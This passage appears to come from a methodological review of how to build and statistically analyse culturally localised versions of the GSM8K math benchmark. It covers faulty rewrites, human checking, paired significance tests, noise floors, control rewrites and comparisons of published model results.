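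In the beach problem with the Somali *tuulo*, Saxardiid counts 50, 70, 140 and 240 people over the week, a total of 500. The model Qwen 2.5-32B wrote out all four numbers but added them up to 400. Karim and colleagues attribute the error to leaving out the first day, but that would give 450, so the model simply added wrongly. In Gheorghe's history test, Claude correctly worked out a score of 41 points and then entered 3 as its answer. The arithmetic in both rewrites is intact, so a tester should repair the formatting and keep them.

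### Five kinds of fault

| Fault | Example | Is the reference answer still right? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed answer | Ten camels in place of ten birds | No | Choose another word or correct the reference answer |
| Ambiguity | A getaway for a father-in-law | It is one of several | State the missing fact in both versions, or discard the pair |
| Added vocabulary demand | *Gorgor* in an English sentence | Yes, if the solver knows the word | Write the whole problem in one language |
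| Implausible quantities | 64 *Sai bhaji*, a tenth of a gourde | Yes | Choose a countable food or a more suitable price |
| Formatting damage | ". 75", "1 / 4", a male name with "she" | Usually | Repair the text and repeat the spacing check by program |

One rewrite can have several of these faults, as the gourde problem does. If the rewrite changes the answer or makes the problem ambiguous, it is unfair to mark a model wrong. With the other faults, a wrong answer is usually a real mistake, but the tester can't attribute it to culture without further tests.

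Of the printed examples, only the camel problem has a changed answer, and it is hypothetical. Still, such faults are easy to create. Tomar and colleagues let GPT-4o-mini change units but not values. Changing every foot to a metre would be harmless in the pool problem, but a similar change would break a problem that requires a conversion, because 36 inches make 3 feet but 36 centimetres don't make 3 metres. Currency subunits can cause the same trouble. An Emirati dirham has 100 fils but a Jordanian dinar has 1,000, so replacing cents with fils can preserve the answer to a problem set in Dubai but would break the same problem set in Amman.

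### How the published sets were checked

Karim and colleagues report figures of 73.8% and 79.2% from their sample of early templates. These measure how well GPT-4o found and labelled the entities, not how many finished problems kept their answer. A template can have "wife" correctly labelled as a family member and still produce the father-in-law problem. With only 130 problems in the sample, each figure is uncertain by about seven or eight points either way. The team gives no comparable figure for the corrected set.

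A reviewer who follows GPT-4o's checking prompt checks whether a word is cultural, but needs to check whether the answer depends on it. In one of the prompt's examples, James is assembling four tables, each with 4 legs, and each leg needs 2 screws. A template that replaces "table" with a blank for furniture counts as wrong, apparently because a table isn't specific to any culture. That replacement would be safe, since the number of legs is in the text. In the pet shop problem the number of legs is not in the text, but the animals passed as cultural words.

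Tomar and colleagues' three annotators, all of Indian origin, were supposed to check for all five regions that each problem kept its structure and numbers, that the new names and terms suited the culture, and that the meaning hadn't otherwise changed. Only problems that passed went into the dataset. But each regional set has all 1,319 problems, so either every problem passed or someone repaired those that failed. It would be surprising if every problem passed, since about a quarter of Karim and colleagues' early templates contained errors. Tomar and colleagues report neither a failure rate nor a measure of agreement between annotators, so readers can't tell how many errors the annotators caught.

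The Arabic set was checked much more carefully, but the final reader was still not always local. Abo Mokh and colleagues hired translators and reviewers who mostly came from the country concerned. For the in-house check of the translations, though, they describe the annotator for all six varieties as a Palestinian computational linguist in her thirties who lives in the Emirates, probably the same person each time. She would be well placed to notice a misunderstood mathematical phrase, but perhaps less likely to notice that a Moroccan sentence sounds strange in Morocco.

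Faulty rewrites are also hard to spot because they look good. Suchdev and Lovato compare this to a known irony of automation: people find work harder to supervise once a machine produces most of it, because the results seldom look as if they need checking. They also point out that words which look right individually may not make sense together in a story. An Easter egg hunt at Eid is one example, since Eid and egg-finding competitions each make sense on their own.

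### What educational testers do

People who adapt exams for several countries have dealt with this problem for decades. The *ITC Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests (Second Edition)* (2017), published by the International Test Commission, contain 18 guidelines, from conditions to meet before adapting a test to documentation afterwards. Only five concern developing the adapted test. Another four concern "confirmation", which means collecting evidence that the adapted version works like the original. Most of the language-model datasets have had rather little confirmation, though a good deal of work has gone into developing them.

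TIMSS, the Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study, offers a more concrete model. It tests pupils in the fourth and eighth grades, and its 2023 round had 92 language versions of the fourth-grade test alone. *TIMSS Systems and Instrument Verification* (Ebbs, Flicop and St. Louis, 2024) describes the rules for adapting the test. A national version must keep the meaning and difficulty of the international one. Translators should change as little as possible. They may replace fictional names with similar local ones, and may replace anything so unfamiliar to pupils that it would get in the way of the question, but they may not make a question clearer or add information.

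Two of the rules require the opposite of what localisation tests do. When translators rename a fictional town, they must not use a real place's name, in case pupils' knowledge of that place affects their answers. All prices are in "zeds", an invented currency that every country must keep, and because a zed has no exchange rate, no price in zeds can be absurd.

A localisation test can't simply adopt the zed, an invented currency, because its purpose is to see how models handle real local ones such as the Haitian gourde, but a version in zeds would be a useful addition. If a model does as badly with zeds as with gourdes, it may be having trouble with any unfamiliar currency. The rule about places is easier to borrow. A story about a 300-mile drive between two invented towns becomes false if the towns are renamed Karachi and Lahore, which are much further apart, and a model may know the real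 distance.

For each change, the national team records the new wording, a translation back into English and a reason. An outside verifier then compares the national version with the international one. Verifiers must be native speakers with formal credentials as translators, and must live in the country or have close contact with it. They mark each problem they find as code 1 if it affects meaning or difficulty, or code 2 if it is minor, such as a spelling mistake. If they are unsure, they use "1?" and refer the problem for further consultation. Replacing a wife with a father-in-law would surely get a code 1, and replacing "Mary" with "his" probably a code 2. A second review covers layout and adaptations. The whole process takes place before the field test and again before the main test.

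Even careful reviewers miss things, so exam designers also look at results. They look for differential item functioning, which means that a question is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. If θ stands for ability, a question has this property when

P(correct | θ, group A) ≠ P(correct | θ, group B)

for at least some values of θ. In practice, designers often match pupils by their score on the whole test. Imagine that pupils in two countries all scored 30 out of 40, but 80% of them solved a particular question in one country and only 50% in the other. Their overall scores are equal, so a general difference in mathematical ability can't explain the gap. Someone should reread that question.

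The matching is simpler with language models because the same model can attempt both versions. For each problem, a tester can count the models that solve the original but fail the rewrite. The pet-shop problem would stand out because models of very different strengths all showed this pattern.

A high count is a reason to read the problem, but doesn't prove that it is faulty. Models learn from much the same internet text and may share a real weakness. Fourteen models are also a small sample compared with the hundreds or thousands of pupils in a normal analysis of this kind.

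### A procedure for checking

These practices suggest a procedure that a small team could follow:

1. Solve the original and write down every fact used, including facts that aren't in the text. For the pet shop, these include four legs for a dog and two for a bird. For the getaway, they include two travellers.
2. Attach those facts to the blanks, so that "animal" becomes "animal with two legs" and "family member" becomes "someone who would travel with the giver". Then make the replacements.
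3. Ask at least two people who know the place and the language to solve the rewrite, without showing them the original or the reference answer. They should write out their steps and mark anything odd.
4. Compare their steps with those of the original solution.
5. Keep the problem, repair it, correct its reference answer or discard it, and record the decision with a reason.

Comparing the steps matters because two different readings can give the same number, just as mistaking an elephant for a camel left the leg count unchanged. It also helps show whether readers disagree because of the text or because one of them made a slip. If one local reader counts one plane ticket and another counts two, the problem is ambiguous, but if both count two and one adds up wrongly, the text doesn't need repair. Abo Mokh and colleagues also read models' wrong answers to Emirati and Jordanian problems, and found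 that some of them followed from a different but consistent reading of the question.

Other readers should follow the same procedure to solve the original problems. Some GSM8K problems were already faulty, and people make mistakes on sound ones. If only the rewrites are checked, a fault present in both versions may look like damage from localisation.

Repairs need some care too. The obvious repair for the getaway is to write that Mary buys two tickets. But if the original still leaves the number of travellers to be inferred, the Solomon Islands version has become easier, which is what TIMSS translators must avoid. The tester should add the two tickets to both versions and run both again. Correcting the reference answer, which testers call re-keying, is suitable when the rewrite has one clear answer that differs from the old one. The pair then tests something slightly different from before,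 so it's better to report such pairs separately. (Some local customs ought to change the answer, and then a new reference answer is the whole point.)

Readers should decide which problems to discard before they see any model's results. Checking only the rewrites that models got wrong saves time but biases the result, because faulty rewrites that models failed are removed while those that models happened to pass stay in the set. The gap then shrinks whether or not localisation makes problems harder. If an unexpected pattern later leads the tester to recheck certain problems, the fair approach is to mix them with others that caused no trouble and have readers judge them all without knowing which are which.

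The work is manageable for a small set. If each problem takes two minutes, two readers who each solve all 250 problems need about 17 hours in total. All six of Karim and colleagues' sets would take about 480 hours, which is probably too much for most teams. Those teams could start with the riskiest labels. Family members and animals appear in at most 86 of the 1,198 problems, and two readers could solve those for all six countries in about 34 hours. Problems with units, small change or decimal prices should come next. Where only names have changed, a program can check most of the text for stray spaces and leftover entities, and readers can solve a random sample.

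Some faults can't be detected by reading a single problem, however carefully. A story set in India with prices in Bangladeshi taka still has a correct answer, and a reader who sees only one such problem may assume the story is about a visitor. The last check is therefore to list every replacement in the set by type, with a count for each, so that an error such as 77 uses of taka in problems meant for Indian pupils is easy to notice.

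## Measuring the difference and separating it from noise

Suppose a team checks its rewrites and gives a model both versions of every problem, and the model solves 95% of the originals and 94% of the localised versions. Localisation could have caused the one-point difference, but so could chance, the way the team scored the answers, or the rewriting itself, which might have the same effect with names from any culture.

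### Counting pairs

A model can solve both versions of a problem, neither version, only the original or only the localised one. The problems with the same outcome in both versions cancel out when one accuracy is subtracted from the other. If *b* problems are solved only in the original and *c* only in the localised version, then over *n* problems

accuracy gap = (b − c) / n

The *b* + *c* problems with different outcomes are called discordant pairs. The two cases below come from Karim and colleagues, who used 1,198 problems. LLaMA 3.1-8B is a small open model from Meta.

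| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Pakistan | LLaMA 3.1-8B, Somalia |
|---|---|---|
| Solved only in the original (b) | 28 | 185 |
| Solved only in the localised version (c) | 15 | 114 |
| Discordant pairs | 43 (3.6%) | 299 (25.0%) |
| Accuracy gap | 1.1 points | 5.9 points |
| 95% interval for the gap | 0.0 to 2.2 | 3.1 to 8.7 |
| McNemar's test | p = 0.066 | p = 0.00005 |

McNemar's test uses only the discordant pairs. If localisation made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way. Claude's 43 pairs split 28 to 15. A fair coin tossed 43 times would give a split at least that uneven, in either direction, 6.6% of the time, so the p-value is 6.6%. This is just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. LLaMA's pairs split 185 to 114, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about once in 20,000 tries, so luck is a poor explanation for LLaMA's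 gap.

With many discordant pairs, a formula gives nearly the same answer. Tomar and colleagues use

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

which is 144/43 = 3.35 for Claude and 4,900/299 = 16.4 for LLaMA. Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level.

Claude's result is so close to the significance threshold that small choices in the test determine whether it is significant. Leaving out the "− 1", a correction for small samples, gives p = 0.047. Karim and colleagues state a one-sided hypothesis, that models do worse on localised problems, but their p-values match a two-sided test, which allows for a change in either direction. A one-sided test would halve Claude's p-value to 0.033. The two-sided test is the better choice, since local details could also help a model, but these choices shouldn't decide whether anyone believes there is a gap. The interval is more informative because it shows that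 the data fit anything from no gap to a gap of about two points.

The interval is also useful when a test finds no significant difference. On the Haitian problems, Claude's pairs split 20 to 17, for a p-value of 0.74. The interval runs from about −0.7 to 1.2 points, so a large effect is unlikely, though a small one is still possible.

Pairing makes the comparison much more precise because it removes the difficulty a problem has in every version. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" reduction in error. The standard error of Claude's gap (the typical size of a chance error) is about 0.55 points with pairing and would be about 0.9 without. Judging the gap by whether the two accuracies' separate intervals overlap is a mistake because it ignores the pairing. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 94% on the originals (interval 92–95%) and 92% on the Moldovan versions (90–93%).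 These intervals overlap, but the discordant pairs split 33 to 10 (p = 0.0006).

The most surprising figure in the table is LLaMA's 114, the number of problems it solved only in the Somali version. Its outcome changed on a quarter of all the problems, and more than a third of those changes favoured the Somali version. Many of its answers were probably close to a toss-up in both versions, since Somali names are unlikely to have helped it with 114 American problems.

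### What strict scoring does to a gap

This is partly because Karim and colleagues count a problem as solved only if all three attempts are right. They wanted to exclude lucky guesses, though these are rare when the answer can be any number.

This strict accuracy makes small gaps look bigger. If a model gets each attempt right independently with probability *p*, it gets all three right with probability *p*³. A model that is right 98% of the time on the originals and 97% on the rewrites then has strict scores of 94.1% and 91.3%, so a one-point gap becomes almost three points.

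Real attempts are not independent in this way. A model gets some problems right every time and others wrong every time, and strict scoring doesn't change the results on those, so it usually widens the gap by less than independence would imply. If LLaMA's attempts were independent, its strict scores of 64% and 58% would correspond to about 86% and 83% per attempt, a gap of 2.8 points instead of 5.9. Its actual gap per attempt is probably between the two. Tomar and colleagues scored single attempts and got between 71% and 77% for the same model on the original problems, depending on the prompt.

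Strict scoring can also add noise. If a model solves a problem 80% of the time in either version, the outcomes of one attempt at each will differ 32% of the time. Under the strict rule, which requires three correct attempts, the model passes each version with probability 0.8³ = 0.51, so the outcomes differ half the time, even though localisation has no effect. This must account for some of LLaMA's 299 discordant pairs.

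Strict accuracy is still worth reporting, because a good tutor should get a sum right more often than two times out of three. But strict accuracy measures consistency as well as ability, and gaps in strict accuracy can't be compared with gaps in ordinary accuracy. A team that has run three attempts can easily report the average score too.

### Eighty-four tests in one paper

Karim and colleagues tested 14 models on six countries, which makes 84 McNemar tests. If localisation had no effect on any model, about four tests would still be significant at the 5% level. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 99%.

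Of the 84 tests, 51 are significant, far more than chance would produce, but it is hard to tell which of the 51 to believe. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. The new threshold is 0.05/84 = 0.0006, and 18 results pass it. This standard is strict, and some of the other 33 results are surely real, but a claim that a particular model has trouble with a particular country is much safer if it rests on one of the 18.

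The same problem affects any table that compares many models. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such comparisons, reanalyses a public ranking and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models are not significant after correction. Tomar and colleagues have even more tests, 150 in all, from six models, five prompts and five cultures.

All 84 gaps are positive, but they are not 84 independent results. Each model's six gaps all use the same scores on the original problems, so a lucky run on the originals makes all six too large. Anything else that favours the originals, such as memorised text, also raises all six. The agreement is good evidence that models did better on the originals than on the rewrites, but much weaker evidence that each of the six gaps has its own cultural cause.

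### The noise floor

A tester can give a model exactly the same problems twice to find out how many outcomes change by chance. The share of problems whose outcome changes between the two runs is the noise floor. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar check, called a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, so any difference must be noise.

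Abo Mokh and colleagues did this for their Arabic problems with three sizes of Google's open model Gemma 4. They ran each model three times on the plain translations and three times on the localised versions. They then counted how often two runs on the same translation disagreed about a problem, and how often a run on the translation disagreed with a run on the localised version. Averaged over the six varieties of Arabic, the results are:

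| Model | Same prompt, run again | Translation against localised version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-2B | 10.7% | 13.7% | 3.0 |
| Gemma4-4B | 6.9% | 7.6% | 0.7 |
| Gemma4-26B | 4.9% | 5.8% | 0.9 |

Most of the changes in the second column would apparently have happened without localisation. If localisation had no effect, the two columns would be about equal, and for the two larger models they nearly are.

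The samples are small, with at most 50 problems for each model and variety. The lowest rerun rate, 1.3% for the largest model in Emirati Arabic, seems to come from a single problem on which one run disagreed with the other two. Localisation changed more outcomes than rerunning did in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and variety, fewer in four, and the same number in one. A split of 13 to 4 would be barely significant if the combinations were independent, but the same problems appear in all six varieties. Localisation probably has a real effect beyond the noise, most likely in the smallest model, but the size of that effect is very uncertain.

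By these figures, rerunning the models would by itself account for most of the changed outcomes in the paper's main comparison. There, the outcome changed on 8.8% of the problems that had something to localise, although accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. Abo Mokh and colleagues conclude that average accuracy hides much of the effect. A rewrite could have a hidden effect by making some problems harder and others easier, but the 8.8% overstates it. The noise floor matters most for claims about how many outcomes changed. It matters less for the accuracy gap, because luck adds to *b* and *c* equally and McNemar's test allows for that.

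Setting the temperature to zero hides the noise but doesn't make a model less sensitive to a change of wording. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. At zero, the model always picks the most likely next token, so running the same prompt again usually gives the same answer. Abo Mokh and colleagues used this setting in their main comparison, where the three Gemma models changed outcome on 12.9%, 8.0% and 5.6% of the problems. Those rates are almost the same as in the table above, where the models were sampling at random.

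A model's score can vary between runs on identical problems, even at temperature zero. The Modern Standard Arabic problems keep their original places and currency, so the versions meant to change only the places or only the currency are identical to the plain translation, which creates an accidental null test. Seven of the eleven models gave identical answers all three times, and the scores of three others varied by at most 0.8 points. Qwen-3.6, run at temperature zero through an online service, varied by 2.8 points, or seven problems out of 250.

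Miller advises against changing the temperature to reduce noise. In Miller's example, a model's chances of answering a set of true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right if its chance was above 50% and always gets it wrong if its chance was below 50%. This removes the randomness within each question but triples the variance between questions. In a localisation test, a rewrite that lowered the chance of success from 51% to 49% would then lower the score from 100% to 0%. Miller recommends keeping the normal temperature, asking each question several times and averaging the scores.

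### Control rewrites

Rerunning shows how much luck contributes, but can't show whether a real drop has anything to do with culture. For that, a test needs a control rewrite: a version made by the same procedure, but with names, foods and money from the original culture. Lisa and Peter become Karen and Tom, and the chocolate bars become biscuits. The gap then splits into two parts:

original − localised = (original − control) + (control − localised)

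The first part is the drop caused by rewriting itself, including the effect of any stray spaces the script leaves behind and the loss of any advantage the model had from memorising the original text. Only the second part is evidence about culture. Neither Karim and colleagues nor Tomar and colleagues had such a control.

The part of the gap that comes from changing familiar text can be large. Xu and colleagues changed only the names in one version of their problems. In English this presumably means replacing some English names with others, which makes it close to a control rewrite. Accuracy fell from 96.0% to 94.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 98.4% to 96.6% for DeepSeek V3, but barely changed for Gemma 3 12B. In Karim and colleagues' study, the average gap over all models was between 1.8 and 2.5 points, depending on the country. The two studies score answers differently, so the comparison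 is rough, but it raises the possibility that much of an apparently cultural gap comes from changing the familiar text.

A control should match the localised version in everything except culture. The Pakistani version of the chocolate problem replaces "Lisa" with "Momna Janjua", so it adds a surname as well as changing the country. A fair control would use "Karen Miller", and "USD 5" where a localised version has "HTG 5".

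### Several versions of each problem

When a script chooses names and foods at random, a few unlucky choices can change the result if each problem has only one version. Xu and colleagues recommend at least five versions of each problem.

They support this recommendation with rankings of 18 models. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked third on the original problems, but seventh when results were averaged over five instances with new names, new numbers and an irrelevant sentence. This fall mainly shows that the new problems were harder for this model, whose accuracy dropped from 85.4% to 70.1%. Using five instances rather than three made little difference to its rank, since it was already sixth with three. Precision is a better argument for using five. The margin of error for the top model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, was 2.7 points with three instances, 1.5 with five and 0.9 with ten, and rankings changed little after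 five.

These margins seem to describe only the variation between instances of the same 248 problems. Five instances of one problem give less information than five separate problems, because a model that misreads a question about ducks' eggs will probably misread it all five times. In Miller's analysis of MGSM, which has 250 problems in ten languages, the standard error was 0.86 points when the 2,500 questions were treated as unrelated and 1.62 when the shared problems were taken into account. To account for this, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resamples whole questions, keeping all the variants of a question together. It also cites a 2026 analysis by Messing, which found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

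If a localisation test changes the numbers, the original and the localised version must get the same new numbers. Otherwise the test compares familiar sums with unfamiliar ones, and researchers would wrongly attribute the difference to the names.

### Reasoning and marking

Many current models can reason at length before answering, and testers can often turn this on or off. Abo Mokh and colleagues turned it off for GPT-5.4, Qwen-3.6 and the Gemma 4 models. Xu and colleagues turned it off where they could and otherwise used the lowest setting. Limiting reasoning makes models easier to compare and keeps costs down, but the scores may not reflect what users get, since many use these models with reasoning on. Teams should test both settings if they can afford to.

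A limit on answer length can have a similar effect. Abo Mokh and colleagues allowed most models 1,024 new tokens and the Gemma models 512, and scored answers cut off at the limit as they stood. If unfamiliar names break into more tokens, the localised answers will reach the limit slightly more often. A tester should count the cut-off answers in each version.

The prompt can distort scores more than either. In Tomar and colleagues' results, Gemma 2 9B solved 9% of the original problems when the prompt simply asked for the answer after a separator, and 75% when it included one worked example. The model could therefore do the arithmetic in most of the problems, but under the first prompt it probably often skipped the working or put the answer where the marking program didn't look. A gap measured under that prompt is weak evidence about the effect of culture, so it is sensible to check that the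 model's score on the originals is close to what it normally gets.

Marking programs need care because localisation changes how numbers are written. Peter and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B scored only 45.2% in Bengali, largely because it often answered in Bengali numerals and the program recognised only the digits 0 to 9. Converting the numerals and making the program less strict about where it looked for the answer raised the score to 86.4% on the same questions and model answers.

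The Arabic test could easily have had a worse form of this problem. Most of the localised versions use Arabic-Indic numerals and most of the plain translations don't, so a model is more likely to answer in those numerals when the problem is localised. A marking program that couldn't read them would produce a gap in scores between two versions in the same language. The Moroccan variety separates thousands with a dot, as the French texts do, and the other varieties use a comma, so the team removed thousands separators before marking. They also checked samples of the answers by hand.

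Currency labels can also cause a program to misread an answer. One that accepts decimals such as ".5" could read "Rs.500" as half a rupee. Answers written as sentences can be misread too, because they may contain several numbers. On the Indian version of Tomar and colleagues' television problem, Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, ended by saying that Rohan spends 8 hours on television and 4 on reading, and the recorded answer was 8. The model was wrong anyway, as the correct total was 36. But if it had written "in 4 weeks Rohan spends 36 hours", a program that took the first number would have marked it wrong.

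### A short protocol

1. Before running anything, choose the smallest gap worth detecting, the main comparison, and the number of problems and attempts. List every other comparison too, so that the correction for multiple tests covers them all.
2. Prepare the originals, the control rewrites and the localised versions with the same numbers in each. Use several sets of names if the budget allows, five being a reasonable target.
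3. Run all the versions in the same period, with the same prompt, temperature and reasoning setting, and the same number of attempts. Online models can change from one month to the next.
4. Compare repeated runs of the same prompt to find the noise floor.
5. Test the marking program on local numerals, separators and currency labels. Then read the answers it marked wrong in the discordant pairs, including those where the model failed the original.
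6. For each problem, average the attempts in each version and subtract one average from the other. Report the mean difference with an interval, both for original against control and for control against localised. Publish *b* and *c* for single attempts as well, so that others can repeat the test.

Step 5 would mean reading the answers to only 43 problems for Claude on the Pakistani set. For LLaMA on the Somali set, it would mean 299, but a random sample would be enough.

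### How many problems a one-point gap needs

Miller gives a formula for the number of problems. For a paired comparison it comes to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

where δ is the gap to detect and V is the variance of the difference between a problem's two scores. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. With one attempt per version, V is roughly the share of discordant pairs.

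Reliably detecting a one-point gap (δ = 0.01) takes about 2,800 problems if 3.6% of the pairs are discordant, as for Claude on the Pakistani problems. That is more than twice as many as the GSM8K test set contains. If 25% are discordant, as for LLaMA, it takes about 19,600. With 1,198 problems, Karim and colleagues could reliably detect a gap for Claude only if it was at least about 1.5 points.

Repeated attempts help because they average out the luck, and the noise floor shows by how much. For the largest Gemma model, 5.8% of outcomes changed between the translation and the localised version, and 4.9% changed on a rerun. So about 0.9% is left for localisation itself, and with *K* attempts at each version

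V ≈ 0.009 + 0.049 / K

A team needs about 4,500 problems if the model attempts each one once, but just under 1,200 if it attempts each one eight times. GSM8K can supply 1,200, and eight attempts at each would produce about 19,000 answers for each model and country, before adding any control rewrites. The 0.9% is a small difference between two uncertain figures, so a team should run a pilot to estimate it for its own model and problems. If it is about right, a set of 250 problems is too small, because the smallest gap it could reliably detect would be about 1.7 points even with unlimited attempts.

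## Results when the problem stays in English

Three research groups have changed the names, money and other entities in GSM8K problems while keeping the text in English. Most models did slightly worse on the changed problems, often by two or three points. The largest drops come from a few isolated scores that look accidental, and some models did better on the changed problems. All the models came out between late 2023 and early 2025, so these results may not describe the models people use now.

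### Fourteen models and six countries

Karim and colleagues tested 14 models on 1,198 original problems and their versions for six countries. The average accuracy gap across models was 1.8 points for Haiti, 1.9 for Moldova, 2.3 for Suriname and Solomon Islands, and 2.5 for Pakistan and Somalia. The gap varied far more between models than between countries. The table shows the four most affected models and the three least affected, using strict accuracy (all three attempts right).

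| Model | Originals solved | Average gap | Largest gap | Countries with a significant drop (5% level) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 64% | 4.5 | 5.9 (Somalia) | 6 of 6 |
| Mistral Large | 92% | 3.2 | 4.6 (Somalia) | 6 of 6 |
| LLaMA 3.1-70B | 91% | 3.2 | 3.8 (Moldova) | 6 of 6 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 77% | 2.8 | 6.3 (Solomon Islands) | 1 of 6 |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 1.3 | 2.0 (Pakistan) | 3 of 6 |
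| Mistral Saba | 87% | 0.8 | 1.3 (Moldova) | 0 of 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 0.7 | 1.1 (Pakistan) | 0 of 6 |

In their abstract, Karim and colleagues give the range of losses as 0.3% to 5.9%, with LLaMA 3.1-8B losing the most. But in their tables, Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium lost 6.3 points on the Solomon Islands problems. They also describe the losses as significant at p < 0.01, but only 41 of the 84 comparisons reach that level. None of the comparisons for Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Mistral Saba is significant even at the 5% level. These two models may still have lost a little, since their scores fell in every comparison, but probably around one point or less.

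Phi-3 Medium's 6.3-point loss on the Solomon Islands set also needs some caution. The model lost between 1.7 and 2.3 points on the other five countries, and no other model lost more than 3.5 on the Solomon Islands set. Every model answered the same rewrites, so badly damaged problems should have hurt the others as well. Perhaps something in the Solomon Islands names or words caused errors in this model alone, or perhaps something went wrong with one batch of its answers. Running it again would help to distinguish these explanations. Without Phi-3, the average gap for Solomon Islands falls from 2.3 to 2.0 points, so the ranking of the countries is not very reliable.

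Karim and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to lose fewer points. The results for Claude and GPT-4o fit that conclusion if those models are as large as people assume, but the results for Google's Gemma 2 models don't. The 27B model lost 2.5 points on average, while the 9B model lost 1.7. The paper's discussion also lists Gemma 2 9B among the models with substantial losses and Gemini 2.0 Flash among those with the smallest, although Gemini lost more (2.3 points).

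Some of the best evidence of a loss of accuracy comes from strong models. Of the 18 results that remain significant after correction for the number of tests, 12 belong to LLaMA 3.1-70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, which all solved more than 90% of the originals. Fewer of their outcomes changed between versions, so a gap of a few points is easier to distinguish from chance. Such a gap can also be a large relative increase in failures. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed about 6% of the originals and 9% of the Pakistani versions, or about 50% more.

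### Five regions and five prompts

Tomar and colleagues tested six open models with between 8 and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). They gave each model the originals and the five regional versions, with five different prompts:

- **Zero-shot:** the prompt asks for the answer and gives no example.
- **One-shot:** the prompt includes one solved problem.
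- **Zero-shot chain of thought:** the prompt tells the model to think step by step.
- **One-shot chain of thought:** the prompt has both the instruction and the solved problem.
- **Chain of draft:** the model should think in steps of at most five words each.

The main summary averages scores across the five prompts. By that measure, LLaMA 3.1-8B lost 13 points on the African problems, the largest loss in the study. Gemma 3 27B gained up to 1.3 points on the African, Japanese and Chinese problems.

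| Prompt | LLaMA 3.1-8B, original | LLaMA 3.1-8B, African | Gemma 3 27B, original | Gemma 3 27B, African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 74.0% | 59.8% | 93.3% | 91.1% |
| One-shot | 75.1% | 71.3% | 94.1% | 91.5% |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 74.7% | 72.7% | 86.1% | 90.7% |
| One-shot chain of thought | 77.0% | 33.2% | 85.0% | 91.3% |
| Chain of draft | 70.6% | 70.7% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| Average | 74.3% | 61.5% | 89.5% | 90.4% |

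LLaMA's 13-point loss comes mostly from the 33.2% score. The model solved more than 70% of the same African problems with three of the other prompts, so it could handle the names and currencies. With the prompt that produced the 33.2%, it solved 73–74% of the problems for each of the other four regions. A failed run or an error in reading the answers seems much more likely than a special difficulty with African stories. Without that prompt, the average loss is 5 points, mostly from the zero-shot prompt. LLaMA also lost between 19 and 25 points with the zero-shot prompt on the Chinese, Korean and Japanese problems.

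Gemma's gain is also odd, because it came from a lower score on the American originals. With the prompt to think step by step, that score dropped by about eight points, while its African score hardly changed. With the other three prompts, Gemma lost accuracy on all five regions.

Tomar and colleagues describe Gemma 3 27B as "notably not prone to cultural variation", but it lost 10.8 points on average on the Indian problems. That is the second-largest loss in their results, and it too depends on one score, the 57% of Indian problems Gemma solved with the zero-shot prompt. When the prompt included a solved example, Gemma solved 86%.

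Qwen 2.5-72B, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a better guide. It solved about 94% of the original problems with each of three prompts (one-shot and both versions of chain of thought). With each of these prompts, its score fell by 1.7 to 4.0 points on every region's rewrites, averaging 2.8. Because the drop appears with all three prompts, one failed run is unlikely to explain it.

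### What the claim about reasoning rests on

Tomar and colleagues also report that models with reasoning capabilities are more resilient to cultural changes. This claim rests on prompts that ask for step-by-step thinking, as none of the six models was trained to reason at length before answering.

The fairest comparison is between the two one-shot prompts, which use the same example. The figures below are average gaps over the five regions.

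| Model | One-shot | One-shot chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 4.3 | 11.5 (3.5 without the African score) |
| LLaMA 3.1-70B | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.3 | −3.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 2.8 | 2.7 |

The gap narrowed clearly only for Gemma 3 27B, because its score on the originals fell. The gap grew for LLaMA 3.1-70B and hardly changed for three other models. The solved example in the ordinary one-shot prompt also shows its working, so both prompts encouraged the models to write out steps. These results don't show that reasoning helps models with localised problems, though it may well do so.

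### African names in English sentences

Azime and colleagues expected models to do better with English names and money, because most training and test data contain them. In the English part of their study, they compared scores on the original problems with scores on English versions containing African entities, which their pipeline produces before retranslation.

LLaMA-3-70B and GPT-4o-mini solved more problems with the African entities than with the original ones, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Aya-expanse-32b, which Cohere built for multilingual use, solved fewer. Gemma 2 27B's results were mixed. Each model behaved much the same way whichever language the names came from.

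Azime and colleagues show these results only in a chart, without exact values. The test was also fairly small, with 250 problems, some of them unchanged. If a tenth of the outcomes changed between versions, the margin of error on the gap would be about four points either way. The agreement across languages is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all of a model's comparisons use the same score on the original problems.

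They also told the models to give only the final answer. This makes answers from many languages easier to compare, but the test then doesn't measure how the models perform in normal chatbot use, where they would show their working.

### Why the studies disagree

Scores on the original American problems differ widely between studies, even for the same model. LLaMA 3.1-8B solved 64% of them under Karim and colleagues' strict scoring, but 82.6% of a 500-problem sample from GSM8K in *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026). Thakur, An and colleagues asked for step-by-step working, scored one attempt, and had a language model judge the answers, so that "a dozen" counted as 12. The two scores are 19 points apart, while most of the gaps attributed to culture are under five points.

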